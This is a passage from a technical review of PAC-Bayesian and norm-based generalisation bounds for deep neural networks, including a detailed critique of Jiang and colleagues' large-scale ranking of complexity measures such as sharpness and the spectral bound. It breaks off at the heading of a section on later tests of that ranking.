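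$$\|f_{w+\nu}(x)-f_w(x)\| \le eB\Big(\prod_{i=1}^D\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^D\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

The proof proceeds layer by layer. Layer $i$ stretches the change accumulated in the layers below by a factor of at most $\|W_i\|_2+\|U_i\|_2$. Its own noise $U_i$ also acts on the unperturbed signal, whose length is at most $B$ times the product of the norms of the layers below. The rectified linear units never enlarge a difference. Because the noise in each layer is at most $1/D$ of the layer's norm, it contributes a total factor of at most $(1+1/D)^D < e$ to the stretching.

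Next comes the choice of noise level. Rescaling whole layers leaves the function unchanged, so the proof can give every layer the same norm $\beta$. With $n$ units per layer and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, the norms of all the noise matrices are below $s\sqrt{2n\ln(4Dn)}$ with probability at least one half. The $\gamma/4$ condition then holds for

$$s = \frac{\gamma}{42\,D\,B\,\beta^{D-1}\sqrt{n\ln(4Dn)}}.$$

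The prior is centred at zero with the same width, so it must not depend on the trained weights through $\beta$. A union bound over a list of possible values solves this, as it did for the list of widths earlier. Substituting $\mathrm{KL} = \|w\|^2/(2s^2)$ gives a bound on $e(w)-\hat e_\gamma(w)$ of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{B^2D^2\,n\ln(Dn)\,\prod_i\|W_i\|_2^2\;\sum_i \|W_i\|_F^2/\|W_i\|_2^2}{\gamma^2\,m}},$$

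leaving out a small logarithmic term. Here $\|W_i\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in layer $i$. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky had already proved a similar bound by counting functions, and their revised version is never worse than this one. The contribution of the PAC-Bayes proof is its simplicity and the direct role it gives to perturbations.

### Why the bound is vacuous

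In the most favourable case the formula allows for three layers of 100 units, $\gamma = \sqrt2\,B\beta^3$, because no margin can exceed $\sqrt2$ times the longest possible output. Every weight matrix also has rank one, which makes each term of the sum equal to 1, its minimum. The divergence is then about 8.4 million nats. With 50,000 examples the penalty is 52, and bringing it below 1 would take about 135 million examples.

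Real networks are far from this case, and deeper ones are further from it. In *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) report that trained layers typically have spectral norms of 2 or 3. With the margin and everything else fixed, the product of the norms grows as follows.

| Layers | Product, all norms 2 | Product, all norms 3 | Growth in examples needed, norms 2 |
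|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 256 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 65,536 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 43 million | 4.3 billion |
| 28 | 268 million | 23 trillion | 7 × 10¹⁶ |

The norm of 2 comes mostly from the random initialisation, not from what the network learned. A square matrix of random weights, scaled to roughly preserve the length of a typical vector, has a spectral norm close to 2, and SGD does not move the weights far from their initial values. The product of the layers' norms would match the actual amplification only if each layer's output pointed in the direction that the next layer stretches most, which does not happen for most inputs.

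The proof uses a correspondingly tiny noise level. In the three-layer example, with matrices like those at initialisation and the same impossibly large margin, $s$ is less than 1% of a typical weight. In Dziugaite and Roy's calculation, the noise on most weights was about as large as the initial weights. They measured how much noise the network tolerates, whereas the spectral bound uses a tolerance derived from norms. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the numerical bounds are much tighter.

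They had hoped that a bound based on norms could explain why networks with more weights than examples generalise. However, even when the margin fully offsets the product of norms, their bound improves on the VC bound only if the weight matrices have some structure, such as many similar units, rather than being random. The measure also predicted generalisation badly. In Jiang and colleagues' ranking, it tended to be lower for networks with larger generalisation gaps.

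### Shaping the noise to the network

The proof adds equal noise in every direction, although some directions affect the outputs far more than others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, keep the margin argument but let the covariance of the noise vary. They describe the network's sensitivity by a matrix $A$ that must satisfy

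$$\|f_{w+\nu}(x)-f_w(x)\|_\infty \le \|A\nu\|_2$$

for every input, where the left side is the largest change in any score. Minimising an upper limit on the divergence gives noise with covariance proportional to

$$\Big(I + \frac{16\kappa\|w\|^2}{\gamma^2}A^\top A\Big)^{-1},$$

where $\kappa \approx 4.05$. Directions to which the outputs are sensitive get less noise, much as flat directions got more noise in Wang and colleagues' analysis of the Hessian.

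The improvement depends on $A$. If $A$ is diagonal, the factor $n\ln(Dn)$ in the spectral bound becomes $n^2$, which is worse for wide networks. For three layers of 100 units, it rises from about 570 to 10,000. If $A$ has rank $K$ in each layer, where $K$ is the number of classes, the factor becomes $K$. With ten classes, this would reduce the penalty by a factor of about 7.5, ignoring constants, but the product of spectral norms remains in the bound.

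The low-rank result also requires a condition that ordinary networks do not meet. If $A$ has rank $K$, any weight change outside $K$ directions must leave every score unchanged on every input. Even a linear classifier violates this when its inputs vary in more than one direction, because a weight change that leaves one image's scores unchanged will alter another's. Yi and colleagues take the $K$ directions from the derivatives of the outputs at an input $x$, and these directions change with $x$. They state that networks without the assumed structure must use the diagonal version. They present no numerical values for trained networks.

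### Noise resilience measured on the training data

Nagarajan and Kolter's argument makes fuller use of trained networks' tolerance for noise. It requires only that most draws of the noise be harmless for each input, whereas the spectral proof requires a single draw to be harmless on all inputs at once. Suppose each image is disturbed by one draw in a thousand. Across 50,000 images, a typical draw then disturbs about 50, so almost no draw is harmless on all of them, even though the average effect of the noise is negligible.

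One can check the weaker requirement on training images, but the bound concerns new ones. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore prove that noise resilience itself generalises. They list properties of the network at a given input that together limit the effect of noise:

- the lengths of the hidden layers' outputs are small;
- the derivatives of each layer with respect to the layers below it are small;
- no unit's input is close to zero, where a rectified linear unit switches on or off.

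These conditions are ordered so that, if the earlier ones hold at an input, noise barely changes the quantities in the next. If the first condition holds on all the training images, it also holds approximately for the noisy network on those images. The PAC-Bayes theorem then shows that it holds for the noisy network on most new images, and resilience shows that it holds there for the fixed network too. The same argument then applies to the second condition, and so on up to the margin. Each step adds a penalty, and the number of steps is proportional to the depth.

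With the prior centred on the random initial weights $w_0$, the resulting penalty is of order

$$D\,\sqrt{\frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{s^2\,m}},$$

where $s$ is now the largest noise level compatible with the conditions measured on the training data. No product of spectral norms appears. On MNIST networks with 40 units per layer, most of the terms that determine $1/s$ were between 1 and 100 and grew with depth like $1.57^D$. The corresponding term in the spectral bound grew like $2.15^D$. At 28 layers, the first growth factor is about 300,000 and the second about 2 billion. The growth is slower but still exponential.

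The remaining term is the reciprocal of the smallest input, in absolute value, to any hidden unit on any training image. An eight-layer network of this width has about 14 million such inputs on 50,000 images. If their values are spread smoothly around zero, the smallest will be millions of times smaller than a typical one. The large reciprocal made the bound orders of magnitude larger than the spectral bounds for shallower networks. The bound became smaller than the spectral bounds only at a depth of 28, and it was vacuous at every depth.

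Nagarajan and Kolter also calculated the troublesome term without the extreme values. Ignoring the half of the units in each layer with the smallest inputs reduced it to about 100. Ignoring the worst 5% of training images left it at about 10,000. These figures are hypothetical because the proof needs every unit to stay on its side of the switching point. But they show that the problem lies in how the proof handles a few units near zero, and a better analysis might let a small fraction of units switch. Nagarajan and Kolter later proved a more general limit on bounds based on uniform convergence, which is discussed below with other theoretical limits.

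### A guarantee for one draw

Another approach keeps the noise in the network but draws it only once. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) develops "disintegrated" bounds, which hold for a single network drawn from $Q$ instead of for the average over $Q$.

A simple bound of this kind follows from the proof of the original theorem. That proof showed that the average of $e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat e(w)\|e(w))}$, over training sets and over weights drawn from $P$, is at most $2\sqrt m$. One can rewrite an average over $P$ as an average over $Q$ by multiplying by $P(w)/Q(w)$. Applying Markov's inequality to the training set and the draw together then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

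$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat e(w)\,\|\,e(w)\big) \le \frac{1}{m}\Big[\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}\Big].$$

The logarithm of the posterior-to-prior density ratio at the drawn weights replaces the KL divergence. For two Gaussians of equal width, this logarithm varies around the KL divergence with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. If the divergence is 5,000 nats, a typical draw gives a value between 4,900 and 5,100. With 55,000 examples, this variation changes the complexity term by about 0.002, so a guarantee for one draw is almost as tight as a guarantee for the average over draws.

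The guarantee's failure probability now includes the draw, so someone who draws ten networks and keeps the best must divide $\delta$ by ten, which adds only 2.3 nats. A more serious limitation is that the drawn network contains noise, so its error will be close to that of the stochastic network, not that of the weights SGD found. Sensitivity to perturbations matters as much as before, because the drawn network has to fit the training data despite its noise.

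Viallard and colleagues designed their bounds so that a learning algorithm can minimise them directly, and they report a significant improvement over earlier methods on neural networks. This is a practical solution for someone who wants a fixed network with a certificate and is willing to train it for that purpose. As an explanation of why ordinary training works, it has the same gap as the bound for the stochastic network.

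### Sharpness on training data and on new data

The exact cost of replacing the noisy network with the one at its centre is easy to write down. Lemire Paquin and colleagues begin with a PAC-Bayes bound on the average loss under $Q$, then add and subtract the loss at the mean weights $w$, on both the training data and new data. This gives

$$L(w) \le \hat L(w) + \big[\text{sharpness on training data} - \text{sharpness on new data}\big] + \text{complexity term},$$

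where sharpness is the average rise in loss under the noise. If noise does at least as much harm on new data as on the training data, the bracket is zero or negative and derandomisation is free. The danger is a network that tolerates noise better on new data than on the data it was trained on, which can happen if its weights fit the training examples in a delicate way.

For a loss that is convex in the weights, noise can never lower the average loss, so one can drop the second sharpness. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound the bracket for all weight vectors up to a given length. The main part of their bound is proportional to $s/\sqrt m$ and to a combination of first and second derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, averaged over the training data, so flatter networks have smaller bounds.

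Every term in this bound except the training loss shrinks essentially as $1/\sqrt m$, even at a fixed noise level, whereas the penalty in the earlier quadratic example fell only as $m^{-1/3}$. Margin-based derandomisation by Arindam Banerjee and colleagues leaves a term that does not vanish with more data.

The bounds require a loss with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes the error rate, and the results for networks require smooth units, which excludes rectified linear units. The noise must also change the average loss by no more than a fixed multiple of $s^2$ for every weight vector considered. The numerical comparisons cover linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer, so the theory shows how flatness can enter a bound for fixed weights but does not yet give a certificate for a deep network.

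### Flatness averaged over training runs

The same difference in sharpness appears in bounds from information theory. These bound the expected generalisation gap using the mutual information between the training set and the trained weights, which is the average KL divergence from the oracle prior described earlier. For fixed weights, this can be infinite. Researchers therefore add noise to the weights in the analysis, which lowers the mutual information, and add a term to the bound for the difference between the noise's effects on the training loss and on the loss on new data.

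Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, found that smaller batches reduced the true generalisation gap of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 but increased an earlier bound of this type. Their bound adds a hypothetical shift of the final weights that may depend on the whole training run, including the data. The shift should follow flat directions, where it increases the loss only slightly. The theory assumes a smooth loss with limited random variation. It bounds the average gap over training sets and runs, so it gives no guarantee for any one network.

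They trained six networks for each setting. The new bound followed the true gap as they varied the batch size and learning rate, and was only a few percent looser than the truth. These are by far the best numbers in this section for an unmodified deep network, but they need careful reading. The penalty for the shift equals

$$\text{gap of the trained network} - \text{gap of the shifted network},$$

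averaged over runs. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly the shift should reduce the information term. As $\lambda$ grows, the shift moves every trained network to its initial weights plus the average update over all possible training runs. Those weights do not depend on the particular training set, so their expected gap is zero. The information term vanishes, and the bound becomes the true gap itself.

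The main comparison used $\lambda = 10^9$, which should be very close to this limit. Peng and colleagues report that the penalty makes up almost all of the bound and depends heavily on gradients of the loss on new data, which they estimated from validation images. The close agreement therefore comes largely from measuring the gap on held-out data, so it is weak evidence that flatness explains the gap. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound cannot certify generalisation from the training data alone.

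### A bound without weight perturbations

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divide the input space into 200 regions and count the training examples in each. Their computable bound is the training error plus a term that depends on these counts. The method uses neither weight noise nor flatness. They assume a bounded loss, independent examples from one source, and regions chosen without using the training set.

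The 30 networks tested were trained on ImageNet and had up to 645 million weights, with test errors of 12–30%. With randomly placed regions, the bounds ranged from 40% to 56%. Regions based on the validation images gave lower bounds, including 30.0% for a large vision transformer with a test error of 20.3%.

However, the added term does not depend on the network or the labels. With random regions, it is 36.65 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network reached a training error of 4.8% on random ImageNet labels, so the formula would bound its error on new data at about 41.5%. Its true error is 99.9%, the same as random guessing. Random labels satisfy all the stated assumptions, so the bound cannot be correct for trained networks.

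The mistake is in the step that compares the training error within each region with the expected error there. The proof fixes the trained network and then treats the training examples as fresh, independent draws, which they are not, because the network was chosen to fit them. The held-out formula fails on training data for the same reason. The argument would work for examples not used in training, but with 1.28 million such images the held-out formula adds only about 0.1 percentage points.

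Than and Phan also report a correlation of 0.986 between test error and a measure of how errors are distributed across the regions. They computed the measure for six networks as a weighted sum of each network's errors on the held-out ImageNet validation set, so it would follow the test error closely whatever the cause of generalisation.

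## Jiang and colleagues' ranking of forty complexity measures

A bound too loose to certify anything can still be useful for comparing networks if those with higher bounds also have larger generalisation gaps. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on small sets of networks in 2017, and two of their three experiments relied on random labels. Jiang and colleagues regard such tests as artificial because random labels change the dataset. They also warn against varying only one or two training settings. A change of batch size, for example, could affect both a measure and the gap even if the two are not directly linked.

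In 2019, Jiang and colleagues trained thousands of networks on correctly labelled images, varied seven common settings, and tested about forty complexity measures. A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained network, without held-out data, that is meant to rise with the generalisation gap. Some of the measures came from bounds and others from experiments.

Jiang and colleagues considered two other ways of testing measures. Comparing the tightness of bounds was uninformative, because almost all of them are vacuous for these networks. Adding a measure to the training objective as a penalty can fail for reasons unrelated to generalisation. The penalty may make optimisation harder, or SGD may already keep the measure low, and researchers cannot remove that effect for comparison.

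### The networks

The seven settings, each with three values, were batch size, dropout probability, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training) and the optimiser. Batches contained 32, 64 or 128 images, and the dropout probability was 0, 0.25 or 0.5. The networks had two, four or eight blocks of three convolutional layers, with 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer. The optimisers were SGD with momentum and two methods that adapt the step size for each weight, Adam and RMSProp. Momentum SGD used higher learning rates than Adam and RMSProp, which shared one set of three values.

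Jiang and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 for each of the $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations of hyperparameter settings. Judging by the architecture, the smallest network had about 490,000 weights and the largest about 47 million, so even the smallest had far more weights than there were training images (50,000). Repeating the experiment five times and training another set on SVHN brought the total above 10,000 networks. The figure of "over two thousand" in the abstract in the 2020 conference programme covers only the main set.

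Every network used batch normalisation because some would not train reliably without it. Jiang and colleagues folded it into the neighbouring weights before computing any measure, because sharpness is easy to manipulate by rescaling. They did not use data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Augmented networks generalise better but often cannot fit the training data completely, so a measure could have scored well just by reflecting a poor fit.

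### When to stop training

Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss on the training set reached 0.01. If every network had trained for the same number of steps, those that optimised faster would have fitted the data more closely. They noticed that the training loss alone can then predict the generalisation gap well, so many measures would score well just by reflecting the loss. They used the loss rather than the training error because the error fluctuates more during training and cannot distinguish networks once it reaches zero.

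They discarded the networks that never reached the threshold, fewer than 5% of the total. The rest had training accuracies above 99% but a wide range of generalisation gaps. They controlled the final loss only approximately, because computing it exactly and repeatedly would have been too slow. They estimated it from 100 random batches instead, so the final losses were spread around 0.01, and even this small spread correlated slightly with the gap.

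### Scoring a measure

Kendall's tau compares two rankings. Each pair of networks counts as $+1$ if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and as $-1$ if it has the smaller one. Tau is the average over all pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and $-1$ for reversed ones. A tau of 0.5 means that the measure orders 75% of pairs correctly.

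A measure can get a high tau just by tracking depth, because depth had a large effect in this study and deeper networks nearly always had smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues consider a measure that depends only on depth and ranks networks of equal depth at random. Its tau is 0.362, close to the scores of several serious candidates, although it cannot predict the effect of changing anything else.

They therefore introduced a second score, $\Psi$, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting. Take learning rate as an example. There are 729 combinations of the other six settings, and each gives a group of three networks that differ only in learning rate. One computes tau within each group and averages over the 729 groups to get $\psi_{\text{learning rate}}$. Doing the same for the other settings and averaging gives

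$$\Psi = \frac17\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i.$$

The measure based only on depth scores well on one setting and about zero on the other six, so its $\Psi$ is just 0.11.

Jiang and colleagues added "oracles", which equal the true gap plus Gaussian noise, to show what counts as a good score. With a noise standard deviation of 0.02, or two percentage points of error, the oracle has a tau of 0.714 and a $\Psi$ of 0.487. $\Psi$ is lower because networks that differ in one setting often have similar gaps, so the noise can reverse their order. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, tau is 0.438 and $\Psi$ is 0.256.

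### Measuring tolerance to noise

The perturbation measures are based on how much noise a trained network tolerates. Neyshabur and colleagues had plotted expected sharpness against divergence at many noise levels. Jiang and colleagues instead computed one number per network, the largest standard deviation $s$ of Gaussian noise on the weights for which the average training error stays within 0.1.

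They found $s$ by binary search:

1. Take the midpoint of the current range of noise levels.
2. Draw several noise vectors of that size, add each to the trained weights, and estimate the average accuracy on random training batches.
3. If accuracy has dropped by more than 0.1, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit of the range. Otherwise it becomes the new lower limit.
4. Stop when the drop is close enough to 0.1 or the range is very narrow.

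The search assumes that more noise does more damage, which they say held for almost all the networks.

With equal noise on every weight and a prior of the same width centred at zero, the divergence is $\|w\|^2/(2s^2)$. The PAC-Bayes measure with norm is

$$\mu = \frac{\|w\|^2}{4s^2} + \ln\frac m\delta + 10,$$

and the corresponding bound on the noisy network's error is roughly $0.1 + \sqrt{\mu/m}$. The 10 pays for choosing $s$ from a list of up to 20,000 values, since $\ln 20{,}000 \approx 9.9$. The last two terms are the same for every network in the main set, so the ranking depends only on $\|w\|/s$, the size of the weights relative to the noise they tolerate.

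This is the complexity term of a valid bound, but the bound is almost certainly vacuous here. For the bound to be below 1, $\mu$ must be less than about 40,500. A network with a million weights would then have to tolerate noise about 2.5 times as large as its typical weight while keeping its training error to no more than 10%.

The worst-case version replaces random noise with the most harmful change in which no weight moves by more than $\alpha$. For each candidate $\alpha$, the algorithm starts from a slightly perturbed copy of the weights, because the gradient at a well-fitted minimum is too small to follow. It then takes gradient steps that increase the loss, pulling the weights back whenever they exceed the limit. It repeats this several times and keeps the lowest accuracy. A binary search finds the largest $\alpha$ for which accuracy falls by no more than 0.1.

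The connection with PAC-Bayes is that Gaussian noise rarely contains an extreme value. With a million weights, all the noise values are below about $6s$ with 99% probability. If no change of that size raises the training error above 0.1, random noise of width $s$ is very unlikely to do so either. The measure with norm is then

$$\frac{\|w\|^2\ln(2d)}{4\alpha^2} + \ln\frac m\delta + 10,$$

where $d$ is the number of weights.

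In the magnitude-aware versions, the noise on weight $i$ has standard deviation $s'|w_i|$, or the largest permitted change is $\alpha'|w_i|$, apart from a small constant. Noise of the same size on every weight can flip the sign of many small weights while hardly affecting the large ones, so even a little may ruin the network. A change smaller than the weight cannot flip its sign. Jiang and colleagues scored the tolerances both within complete bounds and alone, as $1/s^2$, $1/\alpha^2$, $1/s'^2$ and $1/\alpha'^2$, where a higher value means a more fragile network.

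### The ranking

The table gives the main results on CIFAR-10. Its third column converts $\Psi$ into the share of single-setting comparisons that the measure orders correctly.

| Measure | Ψ | Correct pairs | Overall tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness, $1/\alpha'^2$ | 0.516 | 76% | 0.484 |
| Worst-case sharpness with norm | 0.398 | 70% | 0.400 |
| Frobenius norms, rebalanced | 0.378 | 69% | 0.418 |
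| PAC-Bayes with norm | 0.360 | 68% | 0.293 |
| Magnitude-aware random noise, $1/s'^2$ | 0.315 | 66% | 0.365 |
| Path norm | 0.311 | 66% | 0.373 |
| Variance of the gradients after training | 0.292 | 65% | 0.311 |
| Training loss | 0.147 | 57% | 0.149 |
| Spectral bound | −0.434 | 28% | −0.537 |
| *Oracle with noise of 0.02* | 0.487 | 74% | 0.714 |
| *Oracle with noise of 0.05* | 0.256 | 63% | 0.438 |

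The highest-ranked measure is close to the sharpness that Keskar and colleagues proposed in 2016. Its $\Psi$ is higher than the 0.02 oracle's, so for networks that differ in one setting it is about as informative as knowing the gap to within two percentage points. Over all pairs, its tau is much closer to the 0.05 oracle's. It therefore predicts the effect of a single change better than it compares networks that differ in several ways.

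The worst-case bound is always looser than the bound for random noise, yet it ranked the networks better, so a tighter bound is not necessarily a better predictor. Neyshabur and colleagues had found the opposite in their experiments with random labels, so the conclusion depends on which networks one compares.

The previous section derived the spectral bound from weight perturbations. Its correlation with the generalisation gap had the wrong sign for all seven settings. In nearly three quarters of the comparisons, the network with the higher bound had the smaller gap. A version that measures distance from the initial weights did even worse, with a correlation of $-0.508$. Jiang and colleagues tested parts of the formula separately to find the cause, but this did not improve the result.

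Chance in training explains little of these differences. Over the five repeats, the standard deviation of $\Psi$ was about 0.005 for most measures. But the repeats used the same settings and the same stopping rule, and changing the rule matters much more:

| Measure | CIFAR-10, loss 0.01 | SVHN | CIFAR-10, loss 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.256 |
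| Worst-case sharpness with norm | 0.398 | 0.365 | 0.218 |
| Frobenius norms, rebalanced | 0.378 | 0.407 | 0.318 |
| PAC-Bayes with norm | 0.360 | 0.319 | 0.243 |
| Magnitude-aware random noise | 0.315 | 0.336 | 0.153 |
| Path norm | 0.311 | 0.294 | 0.345 |
| Spectral bound | −0.434 | −0.329 | −0.307 |

Worst-case sharpness, the top-ranked measure, did equally well on SVHN. But when training stopped at a loss of 0.1, its score halved and the path norm came first. The spectral bound's poor result is therefore more robust than the top ranking of worst-case sharpness.

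### Results for each setting

The next table breaks $\Psi$ down by setting. Its second column gives the scores for a conventional rule of thumb for each setting. Under these rules, smaller batches, more dropout, higher learning rates, deeper and wider networks and more weight decay should all reduce the gap. Momentum SGD should generalise better than Adam, and Adam better than RMSProp.

| Setting | Rule of thumb | Winner | PAC-Bayes with norm | Magnitude-aware random noise | Path norm | Spectral bound |
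|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| Dropout | 0.97 | 0.15 | −0.08 | −0.22 | 0.27 | −0.76 |
| Learning rate | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.05 | −0.67 |
| Depth | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | −0.91 |
| Optimiser | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Width | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.24 |

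The perturbation measures fail most clearly on dropout. More dropout reduced the generalisation gap in about 98% of comparisons, but the top-ranked measure ordered only 57% of them correctly, and most of the other perturbation measures did worse than guessing. With magnitude-aware random noise, the network with the smaller gap was the more fragile one in about 61% of the dropout comparisons, although one might expect training with randomly disabled units to make a network more tolerant of noise in its weights. Dropout also tended to increase the norms of the weights, which loosens any bound based on norms.

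The measures scored low on width for a different reason. The generalisation gap seems to have changed little with width, since even the rule that wider networks generalise better was right in only 59% of comparisons. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues later trained similar networks for *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) and found that only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference clearly larger than the measurement noise. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against any particular measure. Still, PAC-Bayes with norm did slightly worse than guessing on width, and Neyshabur and colleagues' joint measure had also failed to explain the benefit of width.

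Depth strongly affects the final scores. The squared Frobenius norm of a layer is the sum of its squared weights, and the product of these squared norms over all $D$ layers has a $\Psi$ of 0.117. The rebalanced version in the tables multiplies the $D$-th root of this product by $D$. For a fixed depth the two versions rank networks identically, so their scores for the other six settings are the same. But the score for depth changes from $-0.91$ to $+0.91$, which raises $\Psi$ by 0.26 and moves the measure above PAC-Bayes with norm. A difference of a few hundredths between two measures can therefore come from a choice about depth that has little to do with the theory behind them.

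The rules of thumb can also be treated as a competing measure, one that encodes only the seven settings and ranks any two networks that differ in one setting by the rule for that setting. Its $\Psi$ is the average of the second column, about 0.59, which is higher than the winning measure's. (All four tables of rank correlations in the appendix give the batch-size score the opposite sign, which would lower the average to 0.40. The positive sign in the main text fits better with Jiang and colleagues' remark that the rules correlate positively with the gap in almost all cases, with the optimiser as the exception.) A measure can therefore have a high $\Psi$ even if it only reflects how someone trained the network and does not explain why any of the settings matters.

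### Checking for a common cause

To address this problem, Jiang and colleagues added a test based on conditional mutual information. They wanted to distinguish a setting that reduces the gap by reducing the measure from one that changes each separately. If the settings fully account for the correlation, the measure should carry no information about the gap once the settings are known.

For a pair of networks, let $V_\mu$ record which has the higher value of the measure and $V_g$ which has the larger gap. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two learning rates, 0.1 and 0.01, and two depths, 8 and 16. These combine into four groups of networks, each with a single learning rate and depth. Within each group, one counts how often $V_\mu$ and $V_g$ agree and disagree, and computes their mutual information from these frequencies. One then averages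 the mutual information over the groups.

The original study divides the result by the remaining uncertainty about $V_g$:

$$\hat I_S = \frac{I(V_\mu; V_g \mid S)}{H(V_g \mid S)}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of known settings, $I$ is the mutual information and $H$ is the entropy. A value of 0 means that the measure adds no information about the gap beyond the known settings, and 1 means that it determines which gap is larger. The final score is the lowest $\hat I_S$ over all choices of at most two settings.

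The winning measure scored 0.054, PAC-Bayes with norm scored 0.023 and the path norm scored 0.024. Random numbers scored less than 0.001, the 0.05 oracle 0.050 and the 0.02 oracle 0.164. If both orders are equally common, a predictor that is right 64% of the time scores 0.054 and one that is right 59% of the time scores 0.023. The perturbation measures therefore still carry information when two settings are known, but only a little.

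Jiang and colleagues write that the winner had the highest mutual information overall, but their appendix gives a slightly higher score, 0.056, for the spectral bound measured from initialisation. Mutual information ignores the direction of a relationship, so a measure scores just as well if it consistently ranks networks in the wrong order. A high score can show that a measure is informative, but a theory of generalisation also has to predict the direction correctly.

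Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the test also cannot guarantee that a link it finds is causal. It conditions on two settings, so the other five can still affect both the measure and the gap. Jiang and colleagues could not condition on all seven, because no variation would be left to explain. Dziugaite and colleagues also object to averaging over settings in general, since an average can hide complete failures in particular cases.

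### From noise tolerance to a valid bound

The winning measure depends on how large a relative change the network tolerates. It is not a bound, because it contains no divergence from a prior. Comparing each tolerance with the complete bounds built from it shows how much the rest of the bound contributes. The appendix gives the following values of $\Psi$, averaged over the five runs.

| Perturbation | Tolerance alone | Bound centred at zero | Bound centred at initialisation |
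|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal noise | 0.355 | 0.366 | 0.069 |
| Worst case, equal limits | 0.403 | 0.398 | 0.250 |
| Random, magnitude-aware | 0.316 | −0.126 | −0.134 |
| Worst case, magnitude-aware | 0.512 | −0.058 | −0.545 |

With equal noise and a prior centred at zero, adding the norm to the tolerance hardly changes the score. The norm alone has a $\Psi$ of only about 0.05. Cheng and colleagues say this challenges the idea that both sharpness and complexity are needed, and suggest that the fixed formula for combining them may lose information in each.

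The average changed little, but the scores for some individual settings changed more. In the main run, adding the norm to random-noise tolerance made the measure better at comparing networks of different depths, raising the score for depth from 0.20 to 0.55, but it lowered the score for width from 0.06 to $-0.09$ and slightly reduced those for dropout, learning rate and weight decay.

Centring the prior at the initialisation made the ranking worse, although it had greatly tightened Dziugaite and Roy's bounds on MNIST. This is probably because the networks in this study that had moved further from their initial weights tended to have smaller gaps, so a bound that penalises this distance penalises many of the networks that generalise better. The distance alone has a $\Psi$ of $-0.341$, with strongly negative scores for dropout, learning rate and weight decay. Jiang and colleagues suspected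 that weight decay caused the negative correlation by pulling the weights towards zero and away from where they started, but the correlation was still negative among networks trained without it.

The most striking change is in the magnitude-aware rows. The complete bounds use a prior with the same width for every weight, and Jiang and colleagues choose that width to minimise the divergence. With the prior centred at zero, and without the small constant in the noise, the main term for random noise becomes

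$$\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\frac{(1+s'^2)\,\|w\|^2/d}{s'^2w_i^2}.$$

Every weight adds to this sum, which is smallest when all the weights have the same size. Even then it is $\tfrac d4\ln(1+1/s'^2)$. For 10% noise this is 1.15 per weight, or about 565,000 for the smallest network in the study and 54 million for the largest. The number of weights is likely to affect the sum far more than any difference in noise tolerance.

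All four magnitude-aware bounds score $-0.91$ for depth and $-0.15$ for width, the same as counting the weights. The scores are negative because larger networks had larger bounds but tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Turning the study's best predictor into a bound this way therefore brings back the dependence on network size that PAC-Bayes was supposed to avoid.

Another table in the appendix gives 0.284 instead of $-0.126$ for the random magnitude-aware bound centred at zero. That row matches a differently named variant in the five-run table, so its label is probably wrong. For the magnitude-aware bounds centred at initialisation, the printed formula scales the noise by how far each weight has moved, but the search scales it by the weight itself, so those two scores may not correspond to a valid bound.

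Jiang and colleagues conclude that their experiments confirm the effectiveness of PAC-Bayesian bounds. This is fair for the bounds with equal noise and a prior centred at zero, which ordered about 70% of the single-setting comparisons correctly, but not for PAC-Bayesian bounds in general, since the complete bounds in the table score from $0.40$ down to $-0.55$. Tolerance to perturbation predicts the generalisation gap more consistently, under all four ways of measuring that tolerance.

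The study also leaves out the numerically tightest PAC-Bayes bounds. Jiang and colleagues suggest that optimising the posterior as Dziugaite and Roy did might give a stronger correlation, but this required too much computation for so many networks. The ranking therefore does not test whether non-vacuous bounds predict generalisation better than vacuous ones.

### The study's own caveats

Jiang and colleagues call $\Psi$ only "a *small step*" towards identifying causes. They expect that varying more than seven settings would bring the analysis closer to causal relationships. They tested only convolutional networks, which were small compared with those in practical use, and only on classifying images from two datasets.

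Each ranking also compares networks trained on a single dataset, so it cannot show whether a measure changes with the difficulty of the data. *Position* later found that PAC-Bayes with norm gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 when the architecture and training settings were fixed, although the test errors clearly differed.

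## Later tests of the ranking

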